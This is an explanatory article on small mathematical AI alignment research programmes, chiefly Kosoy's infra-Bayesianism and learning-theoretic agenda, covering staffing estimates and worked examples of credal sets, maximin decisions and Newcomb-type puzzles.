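# Small mathematical AI alignment programmes that continued after the field turned to experiments

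## What these programmes are and what most of the field does instead

AI alignment is the study of how to make artificial intelligence systems pursue the aims that people intend for them. Most alignment researchers now experiment on large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They train a model, measure its behaviour and adjust the training. A small minority does mathematics instead, much of it in agent foundations, the mathematical and philosophical study of what agents, goals and concepts are, whatever they are built from. The empirical turn is the field's general move, from about 2020 on, to experiments on trained networks. Five mathematical programmes took shape around that time or outlasted it, and researchers in each hope to settle a particular question with a theorem.

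### The five programmes

The mathematician Vanessa Kosoy published the learning-theoretic agenda in 2018. She wants a theory of agents that covers both humans and machines and defines what it means for one agent to be aligned with another. The best-known part of the agenda is infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020. In the usual theory, a learner compares its data with a set of possible worlds, called its hypothesis class. The real world is larger than any machine inside it, so this set generally won't include the true world. Learning theorists call this a non-realizable problem. Kosoy and Appel ask how much reward a learner can still guarantee in this situation.

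The natural abstractions programme is the work of John Wentworth, an independent researcher who began writing about abstraction around 2020 and in 2021 started a project to test his hypothesis. David Lorell later joined him. Wentworth suspects that much of human thought consists of concepts that anyone who studies the world would more or less have to arrive at. For example, two people who watch different tosses of the same bent coin will both arrive at the idea of its bias. He wants a theorem that gives the conditions under which two minds with different internal workings must share a concept, so that people could find their own concepts inside an AI system.

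Scott Garrabrant, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, presented Cartesian frames in 2020. A frame is a table. For a gambler who calls heads or tails before a coin lands, the rows are the possible calls, the columns are the ways the coin can land, and each cell holds the resulting world. Most theories of agents take the boundary between agent and environment as given. Garrabrant asked what an agent can control or observe for a given boundary, and which of these facts remain true when the boundary changes.

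Garrabrant followed this in 2021 with finite factored sets, a theory of time and causation. Its basic object is the partition, a division of a set into non-overlapping parts. For example, two coin tosses have four possible outcomes, and the question "how did the first toss land?" splits them into two pairs, as does "did the tosses match?". A partition is thus a variable without labels for its values. Standard methods of causal inference start from variables the analyst has chosen, whereas Garrabrant wanted to use only the probabilities of the outcomes to infer which partitions come before others.

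Unlike the others, the last programme concerns actual neural networks. Paul Christiano, who had led work on language model alignment at OpenAI, founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in 2021. In 2022 he, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu published the first formal account of what ARC now calls heuristic explanations. The usual way to learn how often a network does something is to run it on many inputs and count. ARC wants a method that estimates this from the network's weights, the numbers set by training, and is guaranteed to be at least as accurate as counting.

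### From proofs to experiments

When MIRI began work in 2000, under another name, it had nothing to experiment on, because no existing program resembled the general intelligence its staff worried about. Nobody knew how such a system would be designed, so MIRI turned to mathematics. A theorem about every agent that reasons in a certain way also holds for designs nobody has thought of yet. MIRI's 2014 research agenda included questions such as how an agent should reason about a world that contains the agent itself, and how it should assign probabilities to mathematical statements it has neither proved nor refuted. Others were running experiments by 2017, when Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots by asking people which of two short video clips they preferred. But the networks of the time were narrow, and it was debatable whether experiments on them could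 reveal anything about general intelligence.

Three events mark the change. In 2020 OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model that could do new tasks given a few examples in its prompt. In 2021 former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic, and Redwood Research also started, both to do safety research on such models. In 2022 OpenAI applied the video-clip method to GPT-3, with people ranking the model's answers, and late that year it released ChatGPT. Alignment research now had a training method, a product that used it, and results that anyone could check. MIRI itself ended its agent foundations work in 2024.

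Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) shows the shift in headcounts. The numbers of organisations and staff in technical AI safety rise slowly from 2010 to 2020 and steeply afterwards, with staff growing by an average of 21 per cent a year. The early figures are weak evidence because McAleese gave each organisation its present size for every year since its founding, so he counts 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind as far back as 2010. One reader who remembered 2015 estimated that the field had at most 30 people that year, compared with about 50 in the model, and McAleese agreed that his figure was too high. If anything, real growth since 2020 has been steeper than his figures show.

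Commenters on Nguyen and peterbarnett's *PSA* (2026), a post on how few people work directly on aligning superintelligence, gave different explanations for why new researchers, and some established ones, went into experiments. One argued that theorists had wrongly expected general intelligence to require fundamental insights that would also show how to steer it. In this commenter's view, developers got there with data, computing power and trial and error instead, which left no obvious way to apply abstract theory. Another commenter, who wrote of ARC's methods as "our methods", disagreed in part, saying that many theorists had long believed language models could scale that far. On this account, experiments gained ground because the models became more like the systems people had been worrying about, so work on today's problems came to look more like work on the eventual one. The two explanations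 can both be true, but only the first is a reason to doubt theory.

### How many people do which

The usual source for staffing figures is Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), a catalogue of research agendas that covers the year to 30 November 2025. It estimates staff in full-time equivalents, so two people working half-time count as one. The estimates are three people for the learning-theoretic agenda and between one and ten each for natural abstractions and heuristic explanations. For iterative alignment, which repeatedly adjusts a model's outputs towards what people want, the estimate is over 500 "in some sense". McAleese's table, which is broken down by organisation, allows a partial check.

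| Work | Arb Research | McAleese |
|---|---|---|
| Learning-theoretic agenda | 3 | 2 (Kosoy's group, CORAL) |
| Natural abstractions | 1–10 | no row |
| Cartesian frames, finite factored sets | no entry of their own | MIRI's 10 agent foundations staff, closed 2024 |
| Heuristic explanations | 1–10 | 4 (ARC) |
| Iterative alignment of current models | over 500 | no matching category |
| All technical AI safety | – | about 600 |

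The two columns do not measure the same thing. If 500 people worked on iterative alignment alone, McAleese's total of 600 would leave only about 100 for interpretability (the study of a network's internal workings), evaluations and everything else, yet his largest single entry is the 50 people at the UK's AI Security Institute. The gap comes from how the two sources counted staff at the laboratories. Arb Research included the post-training teams at most of them, the staff who turn a raw model into a usable assistant. McAleese included only teams that work full-time on safety or interpretability, which gave 40 people at Anthropic and 15 at OpenAI. A ratio of 500 to 3 therefore compares product engineers with theorists. The imbalance is still large in McAleese's narrower count, where the active agent foundations groups have eight people out of 604, a little over one per cent, and ARC adds four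 more.

Arb Research acknowledges several limits of its catalogue. Its reviewers are not specialists in most of what they cover, spent about two hours on each entry and used only public information. They say they mostly capture work that is already legible enough to write papers about, which probably puts young theoretical programmes at a disadvantage. One person can also appear under several agendas. The reviewers sent the draft to 50 technical researchers for a quick check, and they thank both Kosoy and Wentworth for help. A reader from AE Studio, a company with its own entry, still found that three papers listed for the company had invented titles, apparently produced by a language model. That error is not in the entries for the five programmes, but it is a reason to treat the catalogue's figures as rough.

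Garrabrant's two frameworks have no staffing estimate. The only related work in the catalogue is a paper on factored space models that he co-wrote, which Arb Research lists under natural abstractions.

No later headcount has replaced these. In June 2026, Nguyen and peterbarnett listed the people working directly on alignment as ARC, parts of Google DeepMind, some scattered people at universities or working alone, and probably a new organisation that had announced itself the day before. They have since called their original title unnecessarily provocative. A commenter who counted honesty training, interpretability and the study of how models generalise as direct alignment work estimated "a few hundred people". The new organisation, then called Sequent and now Resolution, brings together researchers from the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team and from Timaeus, a nonprofit that applies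 singular learning theory, a branch of statistics, to neural networks. It hopes to have 40 to 80 staff within two years. Even 40 would be more than the three programmes Arb Research counted, which had at most 23 people in total by its ranges. Money for theory is evidently available again, though Resolution's founders come from outside the five programmes.

### Coins, bits and what a theorem covers

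All five programmes use probability, and one example covers most of what a reader needs to know about it. A bag holds two bent coins that look alike. One lands heads nine times in ten, and the other lands heads one time in ten. Someone draws a coin at random and tosses it repeatedly.

A probability distribution assigns a number to every possible outcome, with the numbers adding up to 1. On the first toss, heads and tails each have probability 0.5, because the two coins average out. For the first two tosses, two heads have probability 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.41. Two tails also have probability 0.41, and each mixed outcome has 0.09.

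Two events are independent when the probability of both is the product of their separate probabilities. Here that product is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, but the true probability of two heads is 0.41, so the tosses are not independent. A head on the first toss makes the heads-heavy coin more likely and raises the chance of a second head from 0.5 to 0.82. Once the coin is known, the first toss doesn't change the chance of heads on the second, which is 0.9 for the heads-heavy coin. The tosses are therefore conditionally independent, given the coin. The coin's identity is a latent variable, an unobserved quantity that explains what is observed, and leaving it out can lead to large errors. Treating the tosses as independent gives a 1 in 1,024 chance of ten heads in a row, when the true chance is about 17 per cent.

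Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. An outcome of probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of surprise, and a distribution's entropy is its average surprise. The first toss from the bag has an entropy of exactly 1 bit, like a fair coin's. Once the coin is known, each toss has only 0.47 bits, because the likely side carries 0.15 bits of surprise, the unlikely side carries 3.32, and the likely side turns up nine times as often. Someone who has seen only the first toss has 0.68 bits of uncertainty about the second. Training a language model lowers the same kind of score, the average surprise of the next word or word fragment in a text under the model's predictions.

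An idealised learner starts by giving each of the two coins a probability of one half, then updates these probabilities by Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities on evidence. Over any number of tosses, its total surprise is at most 1 bit more than that of an observer who knows from the outset which coin is being tossed. This theorem holds because the learner's probability for any sequence of tosses is the average of the two coins' probabilities for it. That average is at least half the observer's probability, and halving a probability adds one bit of surprise. A loss against a benchmark of this sort is called regret, which for an agent that acts means lost reward.

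The lower limit on surprise also applies to a neural network trained to predict the tosses. No predictor of any kind can average less than 0.47 bits of surprise per toss from this bag, because that much uncertainty remains even for someone who knows the coin. The 1-bit guarantee may not carry over, because it holds for a learner that follows Bayes's rule, and training does not enforce that rule. Training adjusts the weights until the predictions on the training data are good. A researcher could check whether the network predicts 0.82 after a single head, and whether it agrees with Bayes's rule on a thousand other sequences. Agreement would make the guarantee a reasonable bet for that network, but it would not prove anything about untested sequences. ARC hopes to narrow this gap by reasoning from the weights themselves.

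The guarantee also assumes that one of the two coins in the learner's hypothesis class produced the tosses. Suppose a conjuror controls the tosses and makes them alternate forever, starting with heads. The learner starts each pair of tosses undecided between the coins and loses 1 bit on the head. After seeing the head, it gives tails only an 18 per cent chance, so it loses another 2.47 bits when tails comes up. The tail cancels the evidence from the head, and the cycle repeats. The learner loses about 3.5 bits on every two tosses, while always predicting fifty-fifty would lose 2. More data does not help, because neither of its hypotheses describes the alternating sequence.

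## How infra-Bayesianism handles worlds an agent cannot describe

The learner in the conjuror example had two hypotheses, both wrong, and more data did not help. A larger hypothesis class helps only up to a point. Kosoy explained on AXRP, Daniel Filan's podcast of interviews with alignment researchers, that an agent has to compute with all of its hypotheses, so each must be simpler than the agent, but the world is not simpler than the agent. She therefore lets a hypothesis describe some features of the world and leave the others unspecified.

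A Bayesian learner may never settle on a prediction if the truth is not among its hypotheses. Brittany Gelb gives an example in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (2025), part of an introduction to the theory that she wrote for MIRI and then CORAL, Kosoy's group. Her learner assumes that it is watching a coin of unknown bias. After h heads in n tosses, it gives heads a probability of (h + 1)/(n + 2) on the next toss, by Laplace's rule of succession. The tosses actually come in runs that double in length: one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on. At the end of each run of heads, the learner gives heads a probability of about 2/3, just before a longer run of tails. By the end of that run, the probability has fallen to about 1/3, just before a still longer run of heads, and it keeps swinging between the two for ever.

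### A rule for half of the bits

The standard example is a sequence of bits, such as 00 11 11 00 11, in which each even-numbered bit repeats the bit before it and the odd-numbered bits can be anything. The rule is easy to spot, but a Bayesian learner can miss it.

Suppose a learner gives equal odds to two hypotheses about a sequence of bits. Under "copying", each even bit repeats the bit before it, and the odd bits come from a coin that gives 1 nine times in ten. Under "noise", every bit is a fair toss. The even bits do copy, but a process that the learner cannot model supplies the odd bits, and three in ten of them are 1s. Copying has no surprise on the even bits and an average of 2.37 bits of surprise on each odd one, while noise has 2 bits per pair. After 100 pairs, copying is on average about 37 bits behind, which puts the learner's odds against it at more than 100 billion to one. Because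 copying was wrong about the odd bits, the learner now treats every even bit as a fair toss, even though copying predicts those perfectly.

A third hypothesis, that each even bit copies the bit before it and the odd bits are fair coin tosses, would have only 1 bit of surprise per pair and would predict best here. But if only one odd bit in twenty were a 1, it would predict worse than a hypothesis that treats all the bits as independent tosses of a coin that rarely gives 1. The learner needs a hypothesis that follows the rule on the even bits and predicts the odd bits as well as the learner itself does. Such a hypothesis would have to contain the learner's own predictions, which an ordinary learner cannot fit into its class of hypotheses.

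How serious this is depends on how powerful the learner is. Solomonoff induction is an idealised Bayesian predictor that considers every computer program that could have produced the data and gives shorter ones more weight. No computer can run it exactly. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane found in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (2011) that its usual form can fail on the copying sequence. Some programs stop producing output, so the probabilities of 0 and 1 for the next bit add up to less than 1. If the predictor rescales them to add up to 1, it eventually learns every computable rule of this kind, whatever the other bits are.

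Their proof relied on a result they knew only from private communication. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, could not find a public version of it and used a different argument that also gives rates. When a program of k bits generates the whole sequence, the total error is at most proportional to k, plus a constant. When the program fixes only some of the bits, their bound on the total squared error grows exponentially with k, and they do not know whether a polynomial bound is possible. The sum of the unsquared errors can grow without limit. For classification, where each fixed bit is the label of some input, the bound is polynomial if the classifier runs within a fixed time limit.

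Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, obtained a much smaller bound by assuming a reflective oracle, which is a stronger idealisation. This imaginary device answers questions about a program's probable output, even if the program uses the same device. It may answer at random in borderline cases, which blocks the paradox of a program that looks up what it will do and then does the opposite. With this device, the predictor's hypothesis class includes the predictor itself and a rival that repeats its forecasts on the odd bits and follows the copying rule on the even ones. By the same reasoning as for the bag of coins, the predictor's total surprise can exceed the rival's by at most the length of the rival's description plus a constant. The two do equally well on the odd bits and the rival has no surprise on the even bits, so this amount also limits the predictor's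 total surprise on the even bits, however many there are.

An ideal Bayesian can therefore learn a partial rule, so any argument that Bayesians in general cannot is too strong. That leaves learners with limited computing power and agents that have to act as well as predict. On AXRP, Kosoy also objected to reflective oracles as a model of several agents reasoning about one another, because the agents would have to agree beforehand on which type of oracle and prior to use.

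### Hypotheses as sets of distributions

Infra-Bayesianism replaces the single probability distribution in each hypothesis with a credal set, which is a closed, convex set of probability distributions. Convex means that any mixture of two members is also a member. This requirement makes sense because someone who cannot rule out either of two distributions also cannot rule out that a coin toss decides between them. Closed means that the set includes its boundary.

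For the copying rule, the credal set contains every distribution over infinite bit sequences under which each even-numbered bit is certain to repeat the one before. In some members the odd-numbered bits are fair tosses, in others they are all zeros, and in others they follow a pattern that no computer could generate. The set is enormous, but it can be described in one line, so an agent can work with it.

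Kosoy (2017), in *Forecasting using incomplete models*, called convex sets of this kind incomplete models. The paper proved that, under some technical conditions, for any finite or countably infinite list of incomplete models there is a forecaster whose predictions converge with probability 1 to every model on the list that the true process satisfies. If the copying rule is on the list and holds, the forecaster's probability that an even bit will repeat its predecessor tends to 1, even if an adversary who can see the forecasts chooses the odd bits.

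The proof uses a hypothetical betting market in which the forecasts are the prices. Each incomplete model has its own gamblers, whose bets are profitable on average if the model is true and the prices stray from it. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that some prices leave the gamblers with no profit overall, so each gambler's profit is bounded. If the forecasts kept straying from a true model, its gamblers' profits would grow without limit, so the forecasts must approach the model. The market comes from logical induction, an earlier MIRI method for giving probabilities to unproved mathematical statements.

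A model can also partly constrain every observation. Kosoy's example is a sensor with three possible readings, each with a probability of at least 0.1. This model covers any process behind a faulty sensor that gives a random reading three times in ten. Kusum's theorem covers fewer cases, because it deals only with bits and with computable upper and lower limits on the next bit's probability. But it bounds the total error, whereas Kosoy's theorem only describes what happens in the limit.

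Neither theorem is about action. A forecaster only has to bring its probabilities into the set, but an agent has to choose an action, and the best action can differ between members of the set. In *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020), Appel and Kosoy, writing as Diffractor and Vanessa, used the maximin rule to move from forecasting to decisions. A policy is a complete plan for what to do after every possible history. The agent values each policy at its expected reward under the least favourable member of the credal set, and picks the policy with the highest value. Appel and Kosoy call the imaginary opponent who selects the least favourable member Murphy.

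In a later AXRP episode, number 14 (2022), Filan asked what an agent would lose by averaging over the set. Kosoy's first objection was technical, that it is unclear what the average would be over an infinite-dimensional space. Gelb gives an example in which averaging loses money. Two yes-or-no questions have independent answers, each with a 50 per cent chance of being yes. Omega, an excellent predictor, chooses which one to ask. The player can decline, or can answer and gain $1.10 if right or lose $1 if wrong. A Bayesian who thinks Omega's choice is unrelated to the answers expects to gain 5 cents and plays.

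But the Bayesian's planned answers are both right only one time in four. The other three times, Omega can ask a question that the player will get wrong. The true expected value is 0.25 × $1.10 − 0.75 × $1, a loss of 47.5 cents. The Bayesian can avoid this only by adopting what Gelb regards as an odd view of cause and effect, in which the player's own answer influences the truth. An infra-Bayesian player considers a set of hypotheses that covers every way Omega might choose the question. Whatever answers the player plans, at least one hypothesis gives an expected loss, so the player declines and loses nothing.

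### Pessimism with limits

If an agent's only hypothesis were a credal set that allowed everything, it would never learn. An infra-Bayesian agent instead has many hypotheses, each a credal set, and an ordinary prior over them. It takes the worst case within each hypothesis and then averages across hypotheses:

value of a policy = sum over hypotheses of (prior probability × lowest expected reward within that hypothesis)

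Suppose that before each even bit, an agent can either guess the bit, earning 1 if right and 0 if wrong, or pass and earn 0.6. It assigns prior probability 0.1 to the copying rule, under which each even bit equals the bit before it, and 0.9 to a credal set that contains every distribution. Passing every time earns 0.6N over N even bits under either hypothesis. The agent could instead guess according to the copying rule until its first wrong guess, then pass on every remaining bit.

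Under the copying rule, this plan earns N. Under the other hypothesis, the worst case is a wrong guess at the start, which leaves 0.6(N − 1). The weighted total is 0.1 × N + 0.9 × 0.6(N − 1), or 0.64N − 0.54. This is more than 0.6N when there are at least 14 even bits, so an agent with a long enough future will test the rule. If the prior probability of copying were 0.01, there would have to be at least 149.

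An agent that assumed the worst about everything would merge the two hypotheses into one set. Every distribution that obeys the copying rule already belongs to the set of all distributions, so merging would erase the rule. The test plan would then be worth 0.6(N − 1), which is 0.6 less than passing, and the agent would never try it, however long the game. The prior makes the agent willing to risk a small loss on the chance that the world has a regularity it can exploit. The agent passes on every odd bit because neither hypothesis includes a regularity it can exploit there.

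On AXRP, Kosoy gave another way to do the same calculation, which starts by taking one distribution from each hypothesis and averaging them, weighted by the prior probabilities. All the possible averages form a single combined credal set, and each policy's worst case over that set equals its value under the first method. In the example, every distribution in the combined set assigns a probability of at least 0.1 to a sequence that obeys the copying rule throughout, while the merged set has no such minimum.

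### An announcement about an urn

An agent also has to revise its beliefs when it observes something, which causes problems for credal sets. The standard illustration is an urn that the economist Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961. It holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball, and a bet pays 1 if it wins and 0 if it loses.

The chance of red is 1/3. The chance of black, b, can be anywhere from 0 to 2/3, and the chance of yellow is 2/3 − b. The credal set has one distribution for each value of b. A bet on "black or yellow" wins with probability 2/3 whatever b is. A bet on "red or yellow" wins with probability 1 − b, which could be as low as 1/3. An agent following the maximin rule therefore chooses "black or yellow".

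Now suppose someone truthfully announces whether the ball is yellow, and it is not. The obvious way to update is to apply Bayes's rule to each distribution in the set. The probability of black becomes b/(1/3 + b), which ranges from 0 to 2/3, and the probability of red becomes (1/3)/(1/3 + b), which ranges from 1 down to 1/3. "Black or yellow" now wins only if the ball is black, so its worst-case probability of winning is 0. "Red or yellow" wins only if the ball is red, so its worst case is 1/3, and the agent wants to switch to it.

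Both bets would have paid out on yellow, so the announcement removed the same winning case from each. Yet before the draw the agent would have rejected a plan to bet on "black or yellow" and switch on hearing "not yellow", because that plan wins in exactly the same cases as "red or yellow". An agent that reverses itself like this is dynamically inconsistent, and would pay in advance to prevent a switch that it later makes willingly.

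Updating each distribution separately discards how strongly that distribution predicted the announcement and what the agent would have won if the ball had been yellow. If all 60 unknown balls are yellow, "not yellow" had a probability of 1/3, while if they are all black it was certain. Rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1 erases this difference. The worst case for a bet on black is an urn with no black balls, but in that urn the bet on "black or yellow" would have won two times in three, because two-thirds of the balls are yellow.

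Infra-Bayesianism fixes this by keeping the original weights for each b, 1/3 on red and b on black, even though they no longer add up to 1. It then adds a constant for the reward on the excluded branch. This constant is the chance of yellow times the payoff of 1, or 2/3 − b. "Black or yellow" is now worth b + (2/3 − b), which is 2/3 for every b. "Red or yellow" is worth 1/3 + (2/3 − b), which is 1/3 in the worst case, when b = 2/3.

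| Worst-case value | "Black or yellow" | "Red or yellow" |
|---|---|---|
| Before the announcement | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| After it, with each distribution updated separately | 0 | 1/3 |
| After it, with weights and constant kept | 2/3 | 1/3 |

Appel and Kosoy use another example, in which only the constant matters. An agent sees a fair coin and then says "heads" or "tails". In an environment called COPY, it earns 1 for naming the side the coin shows and 0 otherwise. In REVERSE HEADS, it earns 0.5 whenever the coin shows tails. When the coin shows heads, it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". The best policy is to always say "tails", which earns 0.5 in COPY and 0.75 in REVERSE HEADS. Naming the side the coin shows earns 1 in COPY but only 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS.

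Once the coin has shown heads, each answer earns 1 in one environment and 0 in the other. Both environments gave heads the same probability, so updating them separately leaves the agent indifferent between the answers. The constants decide between them. An agent that would have said "tails" on tails carries a constant of 0.5 in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. Earning 0 is therefore worse in REVERSE HEADS, so the agent says "tails", which earns 1 there.

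### The update rule and infradistributions

The general rule needs a little notation. Write E(f) for the worst-case expected value of a reward f before the observation. Let L be the event that the agent observes, and let g be the reward that its policy would have earned if L had not happened. Write f|g for the combined reward that pays f if L happens and g if it doesn't. After observing L, the value of f is

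[E(f|g) − E(0|g)] / [E(1|g) − E(0|g)].

The subtraction and division rescale the values so that a reward of 0 is worth 0 again and a reward of 1 is worth 1. The agent subtracts the same number and divides by the same positive number for every f, so a plan that was better than another before the observation is still better afterwards. If the credal set contains only one distribution, the terms in g cancel and the formula becomes Bayes's rule. If the denominator is zero, the update is undefined, as it is in Bayes's rule for an event of probability zero.

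In the urn, g is 1, because both bets pay on yellow. E(0|g) is the worst-case chance of yellow, which is 0, and E(1|g) is 1, so the values remain 2/3 and 1/3. If the choice is instead between a bet on red alone and a bet on black alone, g is 0 and the denominator is the worst-case chance of "not yellow", which is 1/3. After the announcement, the bet on red is worth 1 and the bet on black is worth 0. The same news about the same urn therefore leads to different beliefs, depending on what the agent stood to win on yellow. This is strange in Bayesian terms, but consistency requires it. Ellsberg pointed out that many people prefer red to black and also prefer "black or yellow" to "red or yellow", which no single distribution can justify. The maximin rule gives both preferences, and the update preserves them.

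The theory needs infradistributions because credal sets are not general enough to represent the result of such an update. An infradistribution is a closed convex set of pairs that meets some technical conditions. Each pair consists of a measure, which is a probability distribution multiplied by some factor, and a constant that the agent adds to the expected reward. The set is scaled so that a reward of 0 has a worst-case value of 0 and a reward of 1 has a worst-case value of 1. A credal set is the special case in which every factor is 1 and every constant is 0. Kosoy and Appel call this case crisp.

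Kosoy prefers an equivalent definition, which she gave on AXRP. It treats a probability distribution as a way to turn rewards into expected values. An ordinary distribution does this linearly, so the value of an average of two rewards is the average of their values. An infradistribution only has to be monotone, meaning that a larger reward never has a smaller value, and concave, meaning that an average of two rewards is worth at least the average of their values. Concavity allows the agent to value hedging. In the urn, for example, a bet on black and a bet on yellow each have a worst-case value of 0, but betting half a unit on each has a worst-case value of 1/3, because one of the two colours comes up two times in three.

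### Newcomb's problem as a credal set

Newcomb's problem is a puzzle about an environment that responds to what an agent would do. A player may take box A alone or both box A and box B. Box B holds $1,000. Omega, a predictor that is always right, has put $1 million in box A if it predicted that the player would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Causal decision theory, which tells an agent to count only the effects of its actions, recommends taking both boxes because their contents are already fixed. A player who follows it gets $1,000, while one who takes only box A gets $1 million.

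Learning theorists normally describe an environment by how it responds to actions, but Omega responds to the player's policy. Appel and Kosoy therefore replace Omega with a set of ordinary environments, one for each prediction it could have made, with that prediction fixed from the start. They also specify that if the player's action ever contradicts the prediction, the player goes to Nirvana, a state of infinite reward.

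| | Omega predicted A alone | Omega predicted both | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player takes A alone | $1,000,000 | Nirvana | $1,000,000 |
| Player takes both | Nirvana | $1,000 | $1,000 |

Each row is a credal set. For a player who takes A alone, the set consists of all mixtures of "receive $1 million" and "enter Nirvana", and the lowest expected reward is $1 million. For a player who takes both, the lowest expected reward is $1,000, so under the maximin rule the player takes A alone. Without Nirvana, its two cells would hold $0 and $1,001,000. The worst case would then be $0 for A alone and $1,000 for both, so the player would take both.

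Kosoy said on AXRP that she first introduced infinite reward as an ad hoc device. She defended it on the grounds that the agent's experience can never contradict it, because Omega never predicts wrongly. She and Appel later found a more natural version, in which a wrong prediction leads to an empty credal set. By the usual mathematical convention, the minimum over an empty set is infinite, so an impossible event automatically gets infinite reward. *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism*, a later part of Gelb's introduction, has a version in which the probabilities may add up to less than 1. The missing part is the probability of a contradiction. Gelb's introduction uses losses instead of rewards, and an outcome with no probability adds nothing to an expected loss, so a contradiction can't be the worst case.

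The infinite version works only if policies are deterministic. A player who decided by tossing a coin would contradict any fixed prediction half the time, and so would expect an infinite reward. Appel and Kosoy treat a random choice as a decision to consult a device in the environment, which may be biased or which Omega may be able to inspect.

Infra-Bayesianism handles counterfactual mugging, another puzzle with Omega, by combining the Nirvana device with the update rule. Omega tosses a fair coin. On heads it asks the player for $100. On tails it pays the player $1 million, but only if it predicts that the player would have paid on heads. If the coin lands heads, the update rule adds a constant of $500,000, half of the million on the tails branch, to the environment where Omega predicted payment. The constant is 0 in the environment where it predicted refusal. If the player pays, the worst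 case is the environment that predicted payment, worth $500,000 − $50 = $499,950, since the $100 is also halved. If the player refuses, the worst case is the one that predicted refusal, worth $0. The agent therefore pays, as it would have planned to do before the toss. An agent using causal decision theory would refuse, because the million is no longer available once the coin has landed heads.

The method can fail when box A is transparent. Suppose that Omega fills the box only if it predicts that the player, on seeing it full, would take A alone. In one environment in the set, Omega predicts that the player would take both boxes, so it leaves A empty. The player then never sees a full box, so the prediction is never tested and the player never reaches Nirvana. The worst case is therefore an empty box, even for a player who would have taken A alone on seeing it full. The method works if Omega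 instead decides by predicting what the player would do on seeing an empty box, because a player who takes A alone even then contradicts the prediction that led Omega to leave it empty.

The dividing condition, which Appel and Kosoy call pseudocausality, is that what happens must not depend on the agent's choices in situations with probability zero. Their infinite version of Nirvana also covers problems that break the condition, but it introduces what they describe as "some mathematical ugliness". The version they tie more closely to learning theory, in which Nirvana is a reward of 1 at every later step, covers fewer problems. *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, Gelb's full sequence, treats the opaque, transparent and noisy forms of Newcomb's problem as games that an agent plays repeatedly. It also contains a theorem that relates the agent's optimal behaviour to the best behaviour in the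 original puzzle when pseudocausality holds. Noise helps because the box is then sometimes full whatever Omega predicted, so the player sometimes faces the situation that the prediction was about. Kosoy told Filan that the theory solves "at least a very large class" of these puzzles.

### What the theory takes from imprecise probability

The sets and the maximin rule in infra-Bayesianism come from imprecise probability, an older field whose researchers represent uncertainty by sets of distributions. In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave axioms under which a rational person maximises worst-case expected utility over such a set. In 1993 they also studied updates that, like Kosoy's, depend on what the person would have received if the observed event had not happened. Kosoy said on AXRP that she knew the field only vaguely when she began.

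Kosoy described the main novelty as the link to reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn by acting and receiving rewards. A typical problem in the older literature involves one set of distributions and one or a few decisions. An infra-Bayesian agent has a prior over many sets and acts over a long time, so one can ask whether it will learn which sets contain the true world and how much reward it loses while learning. Regret bounds put an upper limit on that loss. The infinite sequences, general infradistributions and treatment of predictors all help to analyse this kind of learning. Appel and Kosoy now direct newcomers to Gelb's sequence because the notation in their introduction is obsolete.

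Credal sets can also be combined like statements in logic. The intersection of two sets contains the distributions that satisfy both hypotheses, so it acts as "and". The smallest convex set containing both sets acts as "or". Ordinary logic is a special case, in which each statement corresponds to all the distributions that make it certain. Kosoy hopes that agents could use this logic to build hypotheses out of simpler ones, and that reasoning in it might take less computation than reasoning in ordinary logic. She told Filan that she and Appel had not proved anything about whether it would take less computation.

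## What the learning-theoretic agenda has proved and how critics judge it

Infra-Bayesianism is only one part of Kosoy's agenda, though people often confuse the two. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), she set out the whole plan, from a general theory of agents to a design for an aligned machine.

### The plan and its gaps

The plan starts from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal agent. AIXI predicts by Solomonoff induction and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer can run it, and Kosoy lists four other ways it falls short as a theory of real agents.

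| Problem with AIXI | What the agenda needs | What exists |
|---|---|---|
| It needs unlimited computation | A prior rich enough for the real world, with a best policy that a computer can find | Efficient methods for narrow classes of worlds |
| It does well on average over possible worlds, with no promise about any one of them | Regret bounds, including for non-realizable problems | Theorems, mostly for simple decision problems |
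| Its goals concern only its own observations | Goals about the world itself | Definitions and some examples |
| It treats its own viewpoint as special | Hypotheses that give the agent no special place | Infra-Bayesian physicalism |
| It gives no way to tell which systems are agents | A measure of agency | A candidate measure and several conjectures |

The candidate measure scores a policy by how well it pursues some goal, given some beliefs, with a penalty for goals and beliefs that take long to describe. The penalty is needed because any behaviour, even a rock's, is ideal for a goal that rewards exactly that behaviour. Such a goal takes about as long to describe as the behaviour itself, so the penalty stops it from raising the score. Kosoy derived a few basic properties, such as an upper limit on the score of any policy a program can carry out. She also conjectured that one policy can be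 ideal for two goals only if the goals are equivalent in a certain local sense, which would help a machine infer a person's goals from their policy. She later noted that the conjecture is false as stated, though other versions may hold.

Physicalist Superimitation is Kosoy's proposal for using the finished theory. For each hypothesis in its prior, the machine finds all the agents, picks out one as the user and infers what the user wants. It drops any hypothesis with no user or several. It then chooses the policy that does best on average, judging the outcome under each hypothesis by what the user in that hypothesis wants. To identify the user, Kosoy imagines the machine being switched on in a room with one person, who can read its output while it watches them through a camera. That person would have a shorter loop of cause and effect with the machine than any other agent. The machine acts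 only on what the user wanted before it began to influence them, so it gains nothing by changing what they want.

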